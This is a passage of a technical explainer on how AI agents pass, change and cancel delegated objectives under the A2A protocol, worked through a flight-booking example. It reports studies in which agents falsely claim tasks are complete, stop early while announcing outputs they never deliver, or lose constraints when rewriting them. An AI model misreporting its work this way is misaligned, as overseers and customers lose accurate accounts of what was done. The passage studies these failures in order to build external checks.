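| Direct flight if possible | Booking record and the other flights on offer | Code can count connections; judging the alternatives is harder | Unknown |
| In Helsinki for the appointment | Arrival time and the travellers' plans | Judgment | Probably met |

The last row shouldn't override the broken arrival limit. A person could use it to help decide whether to keep the tickets, but the client agent has no authority to drop the limit just because the booking still serves its purpose.

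The client agent should also apply each check to every item, not just a sample. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on design projects in which a constraint, such as a product name, often applied to many files. On projects with 24 files, OpenAI's Codex agent delivered 98.6% of the files but satisfied only 68.9% of the constraints, because one wrong file was enough to break a constraint. Across all projects, Codex broke 191 constraints, but it followed 117 of those in at least half of the relevant files. Similarly, if a task asks for four refundable tickets, one non-refundable ticket breaks the constraint.

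### Evidence from outside the agent

An agent can mistakenly report success. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had seven language models copy files between storage sites and confirm their arrival. A separate program checked the destination every three seconds without showing the agent its findings. The required copy was visible within the 30-second deadline in only 33 of 56 runs, although the researchers had not introduced any fault.

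Some models entered a site's display name where the system needed an internal identifier. The system accepted the call and appeared to be working, but it didn't move the file. Similarly, an airline could accept a request without issuing a ticket.

The separate program could return three verdicts: fulfilled, violated or not determined. A failed attempt to read the destination never counted as success. In further runs, the system released the agent's completion report only after a "fulfilled" verdict, and otherwise waited or prompted the agent to try again. Every included task without an artificial delay then ended in verified completion. When the researchers delayed the transfers, the tasks that remained unresolved ended as "unverified" instead of "completed".

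Orzechowski and colleagues also kept the original verdict even if a later attempt succeeded, so the record still showed the missed deadline. A client agent could do the same for the late flight, which A2A will continue to show as completed.

Independent evidence helps only with conditions that somebody has written down. If the client agent's program checks the price and the passengers but not the arrival time, it will accept the 21:00 flight no matter how reliable the airline's record is.

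### When the check is wrong

A program that checks one case correctly can fail on the next because it has stored the answer from the first. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write programs to check the work of web agents. In one task, an agent had to reassign a project without changing its status. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the program, so the program required "Active". When the project started as "Dormant", the program rejected the correct result and accepted an unwanted change to "Active".

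Among the programs that passed every original test, 82 of 89 written by DeepSeek Flash and 78 of 83 written by DeepSeek Pro still gave only correct verdicts after a required object or value had changed. For travel, the program should read the deadline from the current request instead of hard-coding "18:00".

Having a model judge each result afresh was more accurate on average than reusing programs, but not always safer. After the changes, Flash scored 97.4% with fresh judgments and 93.2% with its reused programs on a measure that gives equal weight to accepting good results and rejecting bad ones. However, Flash accepted 5.2% of the bad results with fresh judgments and only 2.1% with the programs. Pro did better on both measures with fresh judgments.

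A false rejection can do harm too, because the agent may change work that was already correct. In the experiments by Ning and colleagues, a neutral request to finish the task while preserving completed work led to more correct deliveries than either kind of check. The checks told the agent that its work was not accepted, but not why. A client agent that refuses the Helsinki booking should therefore identify the late arrival and ask the travel agent to propose a fix before changing anything.

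### The delivery-loop study

Ren and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when software decides whether it has finished. Their system, Design Anything, keeps a task contract that records the required outputs, constraints, success criteria, design decisions and open questions. Whenever the model stops, a program checks whether every output exists in the right form and quantity. If not, the program starts another turn and lists what is missing.

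The study compared three configurations on 19 projects, each with 24 required outputs. All three used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Configuration | Outputs delivered | Constraints satisfied | Image and other generation requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses when to stop | 73.9% | 57.5% | 18.6 |
| A generic prompt asks it to continue | 96.9% | 75.3% | 36.1 |
| Full system, including the task contract | 96.1% | 90.4% | 24.1 |

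When the model decided when to stop, six runs delivered less than half of the work. Three of these ended with a request for confirmation, and two with an announcement of further outputs. The generic prompt recovered all six, but it also led the model to regenerate finished work. On the 17 projects with complete cost data, using the generic prompt cost $1.30 per run, compared with $0.43 for the full system.

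The rise from 75.3% to 90.4% can't be credited to the contract alone. The full system also restored planning tools, progress reminders, an automatic reviewer, the loop that names missing outputs, and the ability to run several jobs at once. Any of these could have helped. The loop checked only the type and number of outputs, not the constraints.

The difference could also be due to chance. The full system satisfied more constraints on six projects, fewer on one, and the same number on the other 12, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Each configuration ran only once per project.

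A smaller study by Ren and colleagues came closer to testing the structure itself. On eight projects, they replaced the structured planning tools with an instruction to keep a free-text checklist, and the share of outputs delivered fell by 2.1 percentage points. Removing the tools without a replacement lowered it by 7.7 points. The plain checklist therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit, but eight projects are too few to be confident, and the comparison measured only delivery, not whether the outputs met their constraints.

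## Changing or cancelling a delegated objective

A client agent changes a delegated objective by sending a message to the running task or, once the task has ended, by starting a new one. A2A has no field for marking an earlier instruction as replaced, so the remote agent has to infer which parts of the old request still apply. If the client tries to cancel the task, the remote agent may be unable to stop, and the state "canceled" doesn't show what the agent had already done or whether it undid any of it.

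### Two ways to change a request

Suppose the company raises its price limit while the travel agent is still searching. The client agent sends a message that includes the task's identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-4",
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "The limit is now €2,600 in total."}]
  }
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a remote agent to accept further messages on a running task but doesn't require it to, and doesn't define when a change takes effect. In Strands Agents, each context runs under its own lock, so a second message in the same context probably waits until the current run finishes. If the client agent had lowered the limit to €2,000 instead, a travel agent built this way could have bought tickets under the old limit before its model received the new one.

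A message with a `contextId` but no `taskId` can start a new task, and *Life of a Task* describes such follow-ups running in parallel. This is useful for booking a snowmobile trip alongside a hotel. But a correction sent this way would leave `task-81` running with the old limit, and the two tasks could buy eight seats in total.

A finished task accepts no more messages, so the client agent sends any later change in the same context, without a `taskId`, and lists the old task under `referenceTaskIds`. According to *Life of a Task*, keeping finished tasks unchanged makes each output traceable to one piece of work and spares developers from deciding whether to restart an old task or create a new one.

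The change may also arrive just after the task has ended. The client agent then gets an error and has to send the change as a new task, but it shouldn't resend the same words. "The limit is now €2,600" made sense during the search, but the company now owns four tickets, so the client agent has to specify whether to exchange, refund or keep them.

### Which instructions still apply

After a few changes, no single message contains the whole objective. The client agent might send these four:

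| Message | Task | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `msg-1` | `task-81` | The full Helsinki request |
| `msg-4` | `task-81` | "The limit is now €2,600 in total." |
| `msg-6` | `task-81` | "Only three people are travelling." |
| `msg-9` | `task-82`, which refers to `task-81` | "The appointment has moved to 09:00 on 13 March. Please rebook." |

The travel agent can infer that the travellers should now arrive by 18:00 on 12 March, but none of the messages contains that deadline. It is less clear whether three people may still spend €2,600 or only three quarters of that. A rule that the latest message takes precedence resolves the conflict between €2,400 and €2,600, but it doesn't determine whether the change in `msg-6` also lowers the price limit.

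In A2A, `referenceTaskIds` shows that two tasks are related, but not whether the second replaces the first, adds to it or corrects one detail. Messages have no timestamp or sequence number. Their order in the history is some evidence of which was sent first, but the history may be incomplete.

The reference may not give the agent the old request. Before version 1.2.0, the official Java library didn't load referenced tasks in one common configuration, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*. An agent using that configuration would have received the identifier `task-81` without the task's messages, unless its developers loaded them separately or it remembered the conversation.

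Servers also differ in the history they return. The server in LangChain's *A2A endpoint in Agent Server* returns messages from the whole context by default, so someone reading `task-82` can also see the original price limit. A newer option restricts the history to one task, which would leave only the message about the new date. If a client sets a limit on the number of messages, that limit can be at most ten.

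Structured data can be ambiguous in a similar way. If the client agent sends only `{"maxTotal": 2600}`, the missing `refund` field could mean that the refund rule is unchanged or that it no longer applies. JSON Merge Patch, an internet standard for partial changes, leaves absent fields unchanged and deletes any field whose new value is `null`. A2A doesn't adopt that rule, so a travel extension would have to specify it.

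It's safer to restate the complete objective and specify what it replaces:

```text
Version 4 of the Helsinki request. This replaces all earlier
versions.

Book three seats from Berlin (BER) to Helsinki (HEL).
Land by 18:00 Helsinki time on 12 March 2027.
The total for all three, including luggage and fees,
is at most €1,950.
Every fare is refundable in cash until departure.

The earlier finance approval does not cover this version.
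Do not pay until we confirm a new one.

Keep the tickets under reference FY1234 until we have agreed
on the exchange.
```

A client agent that restates its request from memory could drop a requirement. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, requirements lost their force when a model rewrote them for the next agent. The client should therefore edit a stored copy of the objective and generate the message from that copy.

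The line about finance is necessary because an earlier approval may not cover a change. Someone in finance who approved €2,280 for four seats has not approved an exchange for three. Ghumare notes that under A2A, an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

### What CancelTask does

To cancel, the client agent calls `CancelTask` with the task's identifier. It can also include metadata:

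```http
POST /tasks/task-81:cancel HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "metadata": {
    "reason": "The appointment may be postponed",
    "boughtTickets": "hold"
  }
}
```

Apart from an optional value for routing, these are the only fields. The request has no message or reason field, so a reason can only go in the metadata. AG2's *Tasks & Push*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, recommends using metadata to record who cancelled a task and why. But A2A doesn't define `reason` or `boughtTickets`, and a travel agent that doesn't recognise them could refund the tickets anyway. Some servers don't accept either field. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for one of its cancel endpoints, the request body must be empty.

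The server attempts to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. The client agent could get any of these answers:

| Answer | What it means | What the client agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A task in the state "canceled" | The server has recorded the cancellation | Find out what the agent had already done |
| A task in another state | The cancellation has not taken effect, or the task ended first | Keep checking, or read the result |
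| `TaskNotCancelableError` | The task is in a state that doesn't allow cancelling, usually because it has ended | Fetch the task to see how it ended |
| `TaskNotFoundError` | The identifier is wrong, the server has deleted the task, or the client may not see it | Check the booking with the airline |

Repeated cancellation requests have the same effect as one, so the client agent can safely resend a request after a timeout. If the first request worked, the second could still return an error, either because the task has already ended or because the server has since deleted it. An error on the second attempt is therefore not evidence that the first one failed.

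Servers also respond differently to a request to cancel a finished task. The command described in Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* returns the final state unchanged, while Vectara's *A2A protocol* page documents an error, at least for the older version 0.3. Software that takes every error to mean the task is still running would misread Vectara's response.

### Two tickets already bought

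In this version of the booking, finance has approved four refundable tickets at €580 each, €2,320 in total. The airline charges €40 to refund a ticket. The travel agent buys the tickets one at a time.

| Time on 3 March | Travel agent | Client agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15:31 | Buys the first ticket | |
| 15:32 | Buys the second ticket | Learns that the hearing may be postponed, and sends `CancelTask` |
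| 15:33 | Receives the cancellation before buying the third | |

The travel agent now has three options. The table compares their cost to the company, assuming fares rise by €50 per seat before the court decides on the date.

| Option | Seats held | Total cost if the trip goes ahead | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold the two tickets | 2 | €2,420 | €80 |
| Stop and refund both | 0 | €2,600 | €80 |
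| Buy the other two | 4 | €2,320 | €160 |

Holding the tickets costs the company no more than refunding them immediately, as long as somebody requests the refund before departure. If nobody does, the company loses €1,160. If the court has already dropped the case, an immediate refund is better because it removes that risk.

Finishing the purchase saves €100 compared with holding if the trip goes ahead, and costs €80 more if it doesn't, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of the trip going ahead is above about 44%. Finishing also keeps the total under €2,400, which holding does not if fares rise. But the client agent has asked the travel agent to stop, so the travel agent would need new permission to buy more tickets, even if finishing is cheaper on average.

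The response to the cancellation could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "task-81",
  "contextId": "ctx-19",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_CANCELED",
    "timestamp": "2027-03-03T15:33:00.000Z"
  }
}
```

This object is the same whether the travel agent kept the two tickets or refunded them. It could also be the same if the server recorded the cancellation before the agent stopped, and the agent went on to buy all four. The travel agent could explain what happened in a status message or attach the tickets as an artifact, but A2A requires neither.

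The client agent has to start a new task to ask about the tickets or request a refund, because it can't ask on the closed one. It also can't count on hearing about a later refund, since Google Cloud tells clients to expect no further updates on a task after a successful cancellation.

The Agent Client Protocol handles this slightly better, because a cancelled request can still return either a normal response with partial results or an error that identifies the request as cancelled. For the booking, the partial result would be the two tickets.

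### Stopping, undoing and withdrawing authority

A person who tells a travel-booking agent to "cancel the booking" may want it to stop buying tickets, return those it has bought, and give up its permission to pay. A2A's cancel operation covers only the first of these.

| What the company wants | In the booking | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | No third ticket | `CancelTask`, without a guarantee |
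| Undo its effects | Refunds for the first two | A new task |
| Withdraw authority | The travel agent can no longer pay | The payment provider or whoever issued the credential |

Cancelling a task doesn't revoke a payment credential, so if finance released one for €2,320, it may still work after the task ends. Revoking it would block the third purchase even if the travel agent never processed the cancellation. But the company should keep any separate permission to manage the booking, because the travel agent may need it to request the refunds.

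Database researchers developed a fuller way to undo half-finished work in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, divide a long transaction into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and pair each step that might need undoing with a compensating transaction, C. If the work stops after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

```text
All steps finish:       T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄
Work stops after T₂:    T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁
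```

In the booking, each T buys a ticket and each C refunds one. A compensation doesn't restore the original state, since the company still loses €80 in fees. Garcia-Molina and Salem also use airline seats as an example, saying that a program should undo a reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime.

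A saga can also recover by continuing to the end, in this case by buying the other two tickets. It can't stop halfway, with two tickets bought and not refunded. That half-finished state is usually a fault in a database, but it may be the best choice for the Helsinki trip. An agent therefore needs a saga's list of compensations without the rule that it must always run them.

A travel extension could require the agent to report each purchase together with the way to undo it:

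```json
{
  "purchases": [
    {"ticket": 1, "paid": 580, "undo": "refund",
     "undoFee": 40, "undoUntil": "departure", "undone": false},
    {"ticket": 2, "paid": 580, "undo": "refund",
     "undoFee": 40, "undoUntil": "departure", "undone": false}
  ],
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The client agent could then choose between holding and refunding without asking for more information. Some effects can't be undone, such as the travel agent having told a hotel about the court hearing. Refunds can also fail, so `undone` should change only after the airline confirms the refund.

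FIPA's older standards include a separate protocol for cancelling. The agent that started the exchange sends a `cancel` message with the same conversation identifier, and the other agent replies either that it has cancelled or that it has failed to. FIPA intended the exchange to end in a way acceptable to both agents, which allows them to discuss the two tickets first, whereas A2A's response is closer to a final notice. Like A2A, FIPA doesn't provide fields for refunds or fees.

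FIPA also defined the `cancel` message narrowly. The sender uses it to inform the receiver that it no longer wants the action, not to order the receiver to stop. This fits the booking well, because the company can tell the travel agent at once that it no longer wants the tickets, but the agent may be unable to stop a purchase in progress.

### What the software does

Several kits for building A2A agents mark a task "canceled" without waiting for the work to stop. Strands Agents does this and signals the agent to stop, but the agent may finish its current language model call first. In Agno, another kit, the "canceled" status acknowledges only the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that the worker has stopped, according to its *Cancel Agent Task* documentation.

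How soon the work stops can depend on how often the developer's code checks for a cancellation. a2akit's *Cancellation* describes a small independent kit in which the worker checks a flag at points the developer chooses. If a travel agent were cancelled after buying two of four tickets, it would stop there if it checked before each purchase, but it would buy all four if it checked only at the start. If the worker hasn't responded after 60 seconds, the server by default changes the task's state to "canceled", but the documentation doesn't describe a way to force the worker to stop.

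A developer using a2akit can also end a cancelled task as "failed" with an explanation, or as "completed" to save partial results. A cancelled task can therefore end in any of three states, so the client agent can't rely on the state to identify it.

The TypeScript version of Google's ADK goes further. According to Google's *Cancel agent runs*, its abort signal closes the model request in progress and also reaches sub-agents and MCP tools. ADK keeps events that it has already recorded and discards those in progress. This is risky for a purchase because if the airline has accepted the third order but ADK hasn't yet recorded the confirmation, the company could own a ticket that is missing from the session's history.

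An example of a custom tool in the same documentation shows a good remedy. The tool checks the signal before each item and, if cancelled, returns the number of items it has processed. A ticket-buying tool written this way could report "cancelled, two bought".

In other software, cancelling has not worked at all. ryleymao (2026), a contributor to ADK's Python version, reported in January that its A2A cancel method only raised an error, and proposed a fix that would stop the work and mark the task as "failed". An experimental component in AG2's *A2UIAgentExecutor* has a cancel method that does nothing. The client agent can't tell from an agent card whether cancelling works, because the card's list of capabilities has no entry for it. To test this before delegating a purchase, the client agent could start a harmless fare search and try to cancel it.

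### Cancelling related tasks

`CancelTask` applies to only one task. If the travel agent has delegated the payment to another A2A agent, it has to send that agent a separate cancellation request, and any agent that has delegated further has to do the same. The client agent normally can't cancel those tasks itself, because it has neither their identifiers nor permission.

The kits offer only partial help. Google lists local sub-agents and MCP tools among the places its cancellation signal reaches, but not remote A2A agents. Agno doesn't support cancellation for its remote agents. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that an MCP task can still complete after a cancellation reaches it. `task-81` could therefore be marked "canceled" while a payment agent two steps away buys the third ticket.

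Tasks that the client agent created itself can depend on each other too. In the flight-and-hotel example in *Life of a Task*, the client also books a snowmobile activity and a spa visit at the hotel. If the client cancels the flight, A2A doesn't cancel the other bookings. The client agent has to keep its own list of bookings and cancel them in reverse order, starting with the spa visit, as a saga does when it runs its compensations.

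For the Helsinki booking, the client agent could proceed in this order:

1. **Block further payments.** It asks finance to revoke the payment credential, which works even if the travel agent responds slowly.
2. **Call `CancelTask`.** It gives the reason in metadata and asks the travel agent to hold any tickets.
3. **Establish what exists.** It fetches the task with its artifacts, then checks the airline's records for tickets that the task doesn't show.
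4. **Ask about other agents.** In a new task in the same context, it asks which work the travel agent had delegated and whether that work has stopped.
5. **Decide about the tickets.** It requests refunds or sets a reminder to do so before departure.
6. **Cancel dependent bookings.** It does this only if the trip is off, because a hotel may still be useful after a short postponement.

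## Passing the objective on to further agents

When a remote agent delegates part of its work, it becomes a client agent, and that work gets a separate task on another server. A2A's core fields don't link the new task to the original one, identify who first asked for the work or list the constraints that still apply. The delegating agent has to pass on all of this information. It can't copy every limit unchanged, because two agents that each receive the full budget could together spend twice that amount.

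### A second task on another server

Suppose no single airline has four affordable refundable seats left, so the travel agent asks the booking agents of two airlines for two seats each. Three tasks now exist:

| Client agent | Remote agent | Task | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's agent | Travel agent | `task-81` | `ctx-19` |
| Travel agent | Booking agent A | `task-507` | `ctx-a3` |
| Travel agent | Booking agent B | `task-22` | `ctx-b8` |

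The company's agent can follow `task-81` but not the other two tasks. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an A2A server must check a caller's permission before it returns, lists or cancels a task. Ghumare adds that the server shouldn't reveal whether a task exists to a caller that isn't allowed to see it. If the company's agent asked booking agent A about `task-507`, it would probably get the same error as for a made-up identifier. These rules protect privacy, but they mean that only the travel agent knows how the three tasks are related.

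Tasks have no field for a parent task, so a finance officer who found a €1,260 charge from booking agent A couldn't trace it to the Helsinki request through the core fields. A context identifier is a poor substitute. The travel agent could send `ctx-19` to both booking agents, but version 1.0 advises clients not to supply their own context identifier unless they understand how the server will process it. Even if both servers accepted `ctx-19`, it would show only that the tasks belong together, not which one led to the others. The earlier conversation would also stay on the travel agent's server.

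The travel agent could instead list `task-81` under `referenceTaskIds`. But the identifier doesn't include the address of the server that issued it, and booking agent A would need permission to fetch the task. An investigator with both companies' logs could still search for the identifier.

Some developers have added their own links. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes a product that sends the delegating agent's name and the call depth alongside each A2A message, and limits the depth to prevent endless delegation. *Document A2A super-task extension*, an open issue in a project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, is a request for the developers to document what their extensions do. The name suggests that one of the extensions links a task to a larger one.

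Aion has an extension that forwards a standard trace identifier from server to server, so that operators can match log entries from the whole chain. This works best when the companies share a logging system, which rival airlines are unlikely to do. A trace shows which agent called which, but not what the company wanted. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that A2A's opaque agents make it harder to find faults and assign liability, and that production systems will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

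The easiest fix is for the travel agent to keep the table above as a record and attach it to `task-81` as an artifact. The company would then know whom to ask about each charge, but it would have to trust the travel agent to list every task.

### Why every client looks like the user

Each A2A message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client as an application or agent that acts for a user or another system, so "user" means only that the message came from the client's side. The travel agent might send this to booking agent A:

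```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-t7",
    "taskId": "task-507",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Finance has approved. Please pay for the two seats."}]
  }
}
```

A finance officer may have written those words, the company's agent may have reported them, or the travel agent's model may have inferred them from a message that finance was "looking at it". The message's role is the same in all three cases. If booking agent A's software presents the message to its model as the user's instruction, the model may treat an intermediary's guess as a person's decision.

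A2A's 2025 specification kept identity out of the messages and left it to the HTTP connection. According to API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, version 1.0 still relies on ordinary web authentication, and each server applies its own policy to the caller. Booking agent A can therefore verify that the travel company is calling, but not that the company is acting for this customer or that the customer's finance department approved anything.

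dasith.me's *Who's calling?*, a talk on agent identity, has a similar example. A user asks an agent to book a conference trip to Sydney for under $2,000, and the agent is about to charge $9,000. The booking service receives an amount and a fare code, and has to work out whether the user, the application or the agent authorised the charge.

Longer chains make such mistakes more likely to spread. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches of intent pass quickly from one agent to the next when each complies without question. Booking agent A has no obvious reason to doubt "Finance has approved", because it has never seen the company's instructions. A more careful travel agent would name the source, for example by writing "The company's agent told us at 15:28 on 3 March that finance had approved." The claim would still be unproven, but booking agent A would know whom to ask.

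### What Eon built around A2A

The data company Eon had a problem in production with tasks that didn't identify the original requester. Its assistant, Buzz, answers employees' questions by passing them to specialist agents, and some definitions depend on who is asking. "Active customer", for instance, can mean different things to different teams and regions. If Buzz passes on a question without the asker's identity, the remote agent answers as a general service account, and the number it returns may be wrong for the person who asked.

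In an August 2026 account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Eon's engineers describe putting the identity into the context identifier, in this form:

```text
ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}
```

The remote agent splits the string to recover the user and the session. It then reads Eon's data catalogue with that user's access token, so the answer uses only data the user is allowed to see. The token is essential to security because a context identifier is only text, and if the remote agent trusted the name in it without proof, any client could insert a colleague's name.

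Eon can do this because it controls both agents. An unfamiliar agent might treat the same string as an arbitrary label, or store it in logs where the employee's name doesn't belong. Eon still runs version 0.3 of A2A, but its engineers found the same gap in version 1.0, which lets a remote agent ask the user for permission during a task but has no standard place to record who is asking. The engineers would like the specification to add one.

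They considered provenance, the record of where an answer came from, an even bigger gap. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" is hard for a second person to check without knowing which data and definitions produced it. Eon therefore wrote an extension that attaches a structured record, called `DataContext`, to the message's metadata. The record contains:

- the query that the remote agent ran;
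- the meaning of the terms in it;
- the sources, and how recent each one was;
- a confidence level with caveats;
- flags for data governance.

The software removes the result rows before the record reaches the coordinating agent, so the agent receives the evidence without a second copy of the data. But it drops malformed records silently. A warning would be safer, because a reader could otherwise receive the answer without knowing that the evidence is missing.

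Eon adds identity, which agents pass down the chain with the request, and provenance, which they send back up with the result. The Helsinki booking needs both because booking agent A has to know whose finance department must approve, and the company has to know which airline's fare rules support the word "refundable".

Other developers have built similar workarounds. In *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents*, Lukasz uses an extension to pass session data, such as a user profile, to a remote agent. Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) begins with the problem that an agent on another server can't understand follow-up questions without the earlier conversation. For longer chains, a separate provenance format from Microsoft gives each record its parent's identifier, so a reader can trace a response back to the user's input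 through every agent that handled it. In its example, confidential customer data keeps its "confidential" label after an agent summarises it for another.

### Dividing a limit between agents

The travel agent has to give each booking agent a price limit. If it copies €2,400 into both requests, each booking agent can stay within its limit while the two together spend €4,800. Neither can detect the problem, because neither has information about the other.

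The amounts have to satisfy a simple condition:

```text
b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + r  ≤  L − s
```

Here *L* is the original limit, *s* is what the travel agent has already spent, each *b* is the amount it allots to one agent, and *r* is a reserve for its own fees and unexpected costs.

An equal split of €1,200 each satisfies this condition but may fail unnecessarily. Suppose one seat costs €1,260 from booking agent A and the other costs €1,040 from booking agent B. The total of €2,300 is within the limit, but booking agent A would report that it found nothing for €1,200. The travel agent should ask both for quotes first and then allot €1,260 and €1,040, with €100 in reserve. Asking first also avoids revealing a price ceiling to a seller before it has named a price.

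If booking agent A fails, the travel agent can give A's €1,260 to another agent only once it knows that A has bought nothing. The state "canceled" is not enough evidence. Booking agents A and B should also both hold their seats before either pays, because otherwise B could buy two tickets just before A finds that its two are gone.

Most other parts of the request need different treatment:

| Part of the request | Rule | In the flight booking |
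|---|---|---|
| A shared maximum | Divide it so that the parts don't exceed the whole | €1,260 and €1,040, with €100 in reserve |
| A quantity to deliver | Divide it so that the parts equal the whole | Two seats each |
| A condition on every item | Copy it unchanged | Cash refund; arrival by 18:00 on 11 March |
| A prohibition | Copy it unchanged | No payment before finance approves |
| A permission | Narrow it to what the next agent needs | Hold seats on one airline |
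| A deadline for the work | Bring it forward | Quotes by noon, so that there is time to combine them |
| A condition on the whole result | Keep it and check it | Four seats in total, or none |

Thresholds are easy to pass on incorrectly. If the company wants the travel agent to ask before spending more than €2,000, copying that rule to both booking agents doesn't work, because purchases of €1,260 and €1,040 are each below the threshold but total €2,300. The travel agent has to apply the rule to the total before either booking agent buys anything.

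Agents should pass on prohibitions word for word, since Sun and colleagues found that most bans disappeared when a model compressed them over several steps. But even an exact copy can mean something different when another agent sends it. The Helsinki request includes the sentence "Do not pay until we confirm that finance has approved." When the travel agent forwards it, "we" appears to mean the travel agent, and "finance" could mean the travel agency's own accounts department. The company's agent can prevent this by naming the parties in the original request.

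Authority should become narrower with each step. The travel agent may search all airlines, but booking agent A needs to sell seats on only one. It also shouldn't delegate further without permission, a limit that LDP's contracts can record but don't enforce. If booking agent A passes the work on and charges a €30 fee, it has €1,230 of its €1,260 left to allot.

### Approvals that travel back up the chain

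A2A lets the last agent in a chain ask for permission. As Ghumare describes it, booking agent A can put `task-507` into the "authentication required" state. The travel agent then puts `task-81` into the same state and passes the request up to the company's agent, which asks finance.

If finance sends a payment credential back through the messages, every agent in between can read it. Ghumare therefore recommends sending credentials to the requesting agent through a separate channel that it controls.

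The request can also lose detail on the way up. Booking agent A may ask to charge €1,260 for two seats, and the company's agent may receive only "The airline needs approval to pay." According to AGNTCY, the specification doesn't define what a grant covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. A "yes" from finance could then cover booking agent A's tickets, both pairs of tickets or any later change. AGNTCY argues for permissions that apply to a single task. Here, finance could approve "€1,260 to airline A for two refundable seats, valid until 18:00 today", which is much less ambiguous.

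### Three ways to pass on the objective

The travel agent can attach the original request, translate it into typed constraints, or rely on signed credentials that code checks. Each method protects a different part of the objective and reveals different information to the next agent.

**Attaching the original request** protects the wording. Booking agent A receives the ban on early payment, the reason for the deadline and the preference for direct flights, all without a rewrite. The attachment needs a covering note, though, because the original asks for four seats and allows €2,400:

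```text
Book only two of the four seats in the attached request.
Your limit for both seats, including luggage and fees, is €1,260.
All other requirements apply unchanged.
The attached request comes from our customer. We have not edited it.
```

Booking agent A has to take the last sentence on trust unless the company signed the request. Agent Guild's *A2A Machine Envelope Extension v1* defines a signed envelope that ties a message to its sender, receiver, purpose and expiry time. According to its documentation, the envelope proves who authorised the message and for which receiver, but not that the contents are true or safe. An envelope addressed to the travel agent would therefore show booking agent A what the company had asked for, but it wouldn't be an order to booking agent A.

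This option discloses the most. An airline's agent receives the total budget, the appointment in Helsinki and the company's approval process, and it could use the budget to raise its price. The travel agent could delete the sensitive lines, but an ordinary signature would no longer match the text. It's better for the company's agent to write and sign a second version meant for forwarding.

In the draft internet specification *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), Chapman proposes encrypted messages that carry a signed purpose and an expiry date. The signature shows what the sender permitted, but cryptography can't stop a dishonest receiver from using the information for something else.

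If the company or the airline later disputes what the request contained, a record can help verify the exact text without disclosing it. The receipts in Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* store only a hash, a short code that software calculates from the message. Anyone with a copy of the message can recalculate the hash and check whether the copy matches the original.

**Typed inherited constraints** reveal less. A travel extension could define this data part for booking agent A:

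```json
{
  "inheritedLimits": {
    "originalRequest": "msg-1",
    "seats": 2,
    "maxTotal": 1260,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "arriveBy": "2027-03-11T18:00:00+02:00",
    "refund": "cash-until-departure",
    "payOnlyAfter": "customer-finance-approval",
    "mayDelegate": false
  }
}
```

Before sending the typed version, the travel agent's software can compare each value with the original and reject any that is looser, such as a later arrival or a higher price. It can also check the combined amount for both booking agents. Booking agent A can't repeat these checks without seeing the original limits and B's share, which the typed version is supposed to keep private, so the company has to rely on the travel agent's checks. The typed version also omits the purpose of the trip.

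**Signed credentials** protect actions that another system checks. For example, the payment company Adyen documents a payment token that works at only one merchant. With such a token and a €1,260 ceiling, booking agent A couldn't pay a hotel or charge €2,400, however its model interpreted the task. Like a payment mandate, the token wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong tickets within the ceiling.

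Credentials can also prove who delegated to whom. In *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, Trujillo (2026) proposes signed chains that show which agent started which, and explicit authorisation for contact between organisations. Such a chain would help booking agent A check that the travel agent is acting for a real customer. It could also reveal to suppliers who the travel company's customers are, which the company may consider a trade secret.

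A signature alone doesn't prevent double spending. If the travel agent derives two tokens from one €2,400 authorisation without lowering the ceilings, both tokens are valid. The second payment will fail only if the payment provider counts all charges against the original authorisation.

| Remedy | What it protects | What can still go wrong | What the next agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, attached verbatim | Wording, purpose and priorities | The agent applies the full budget or books all four seats | Everything in the request |
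| Typed inherited constraints | Values that have a field | The travel agent divides the limit wrongly; the purpose is lost | Its own share and conditions |
| Signed credentials | Actions that a system checks, such as payment | The agent buys the wrong tickets within its limit | Who granted the authority, and how far it extends |

The remedies work well together. For the Helsinki trip, the company's agent could sign a short version of the request for forwarding that includes "a fixed appointment at 09:00 on 12 March" but leaves out the €2,400. The travel agent would attach this version to both booking requests and add the typed limits for each airline. Finance would then issue one payment token for €1,260 and another for €1,040, each valid at a single airline. Even if the travel agent mistakenly wrote €2,400 in both requests, the two booking agents could charge the company no more than €2,300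 in total with those tokens.

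## Testing whether a handoff preserves the objective

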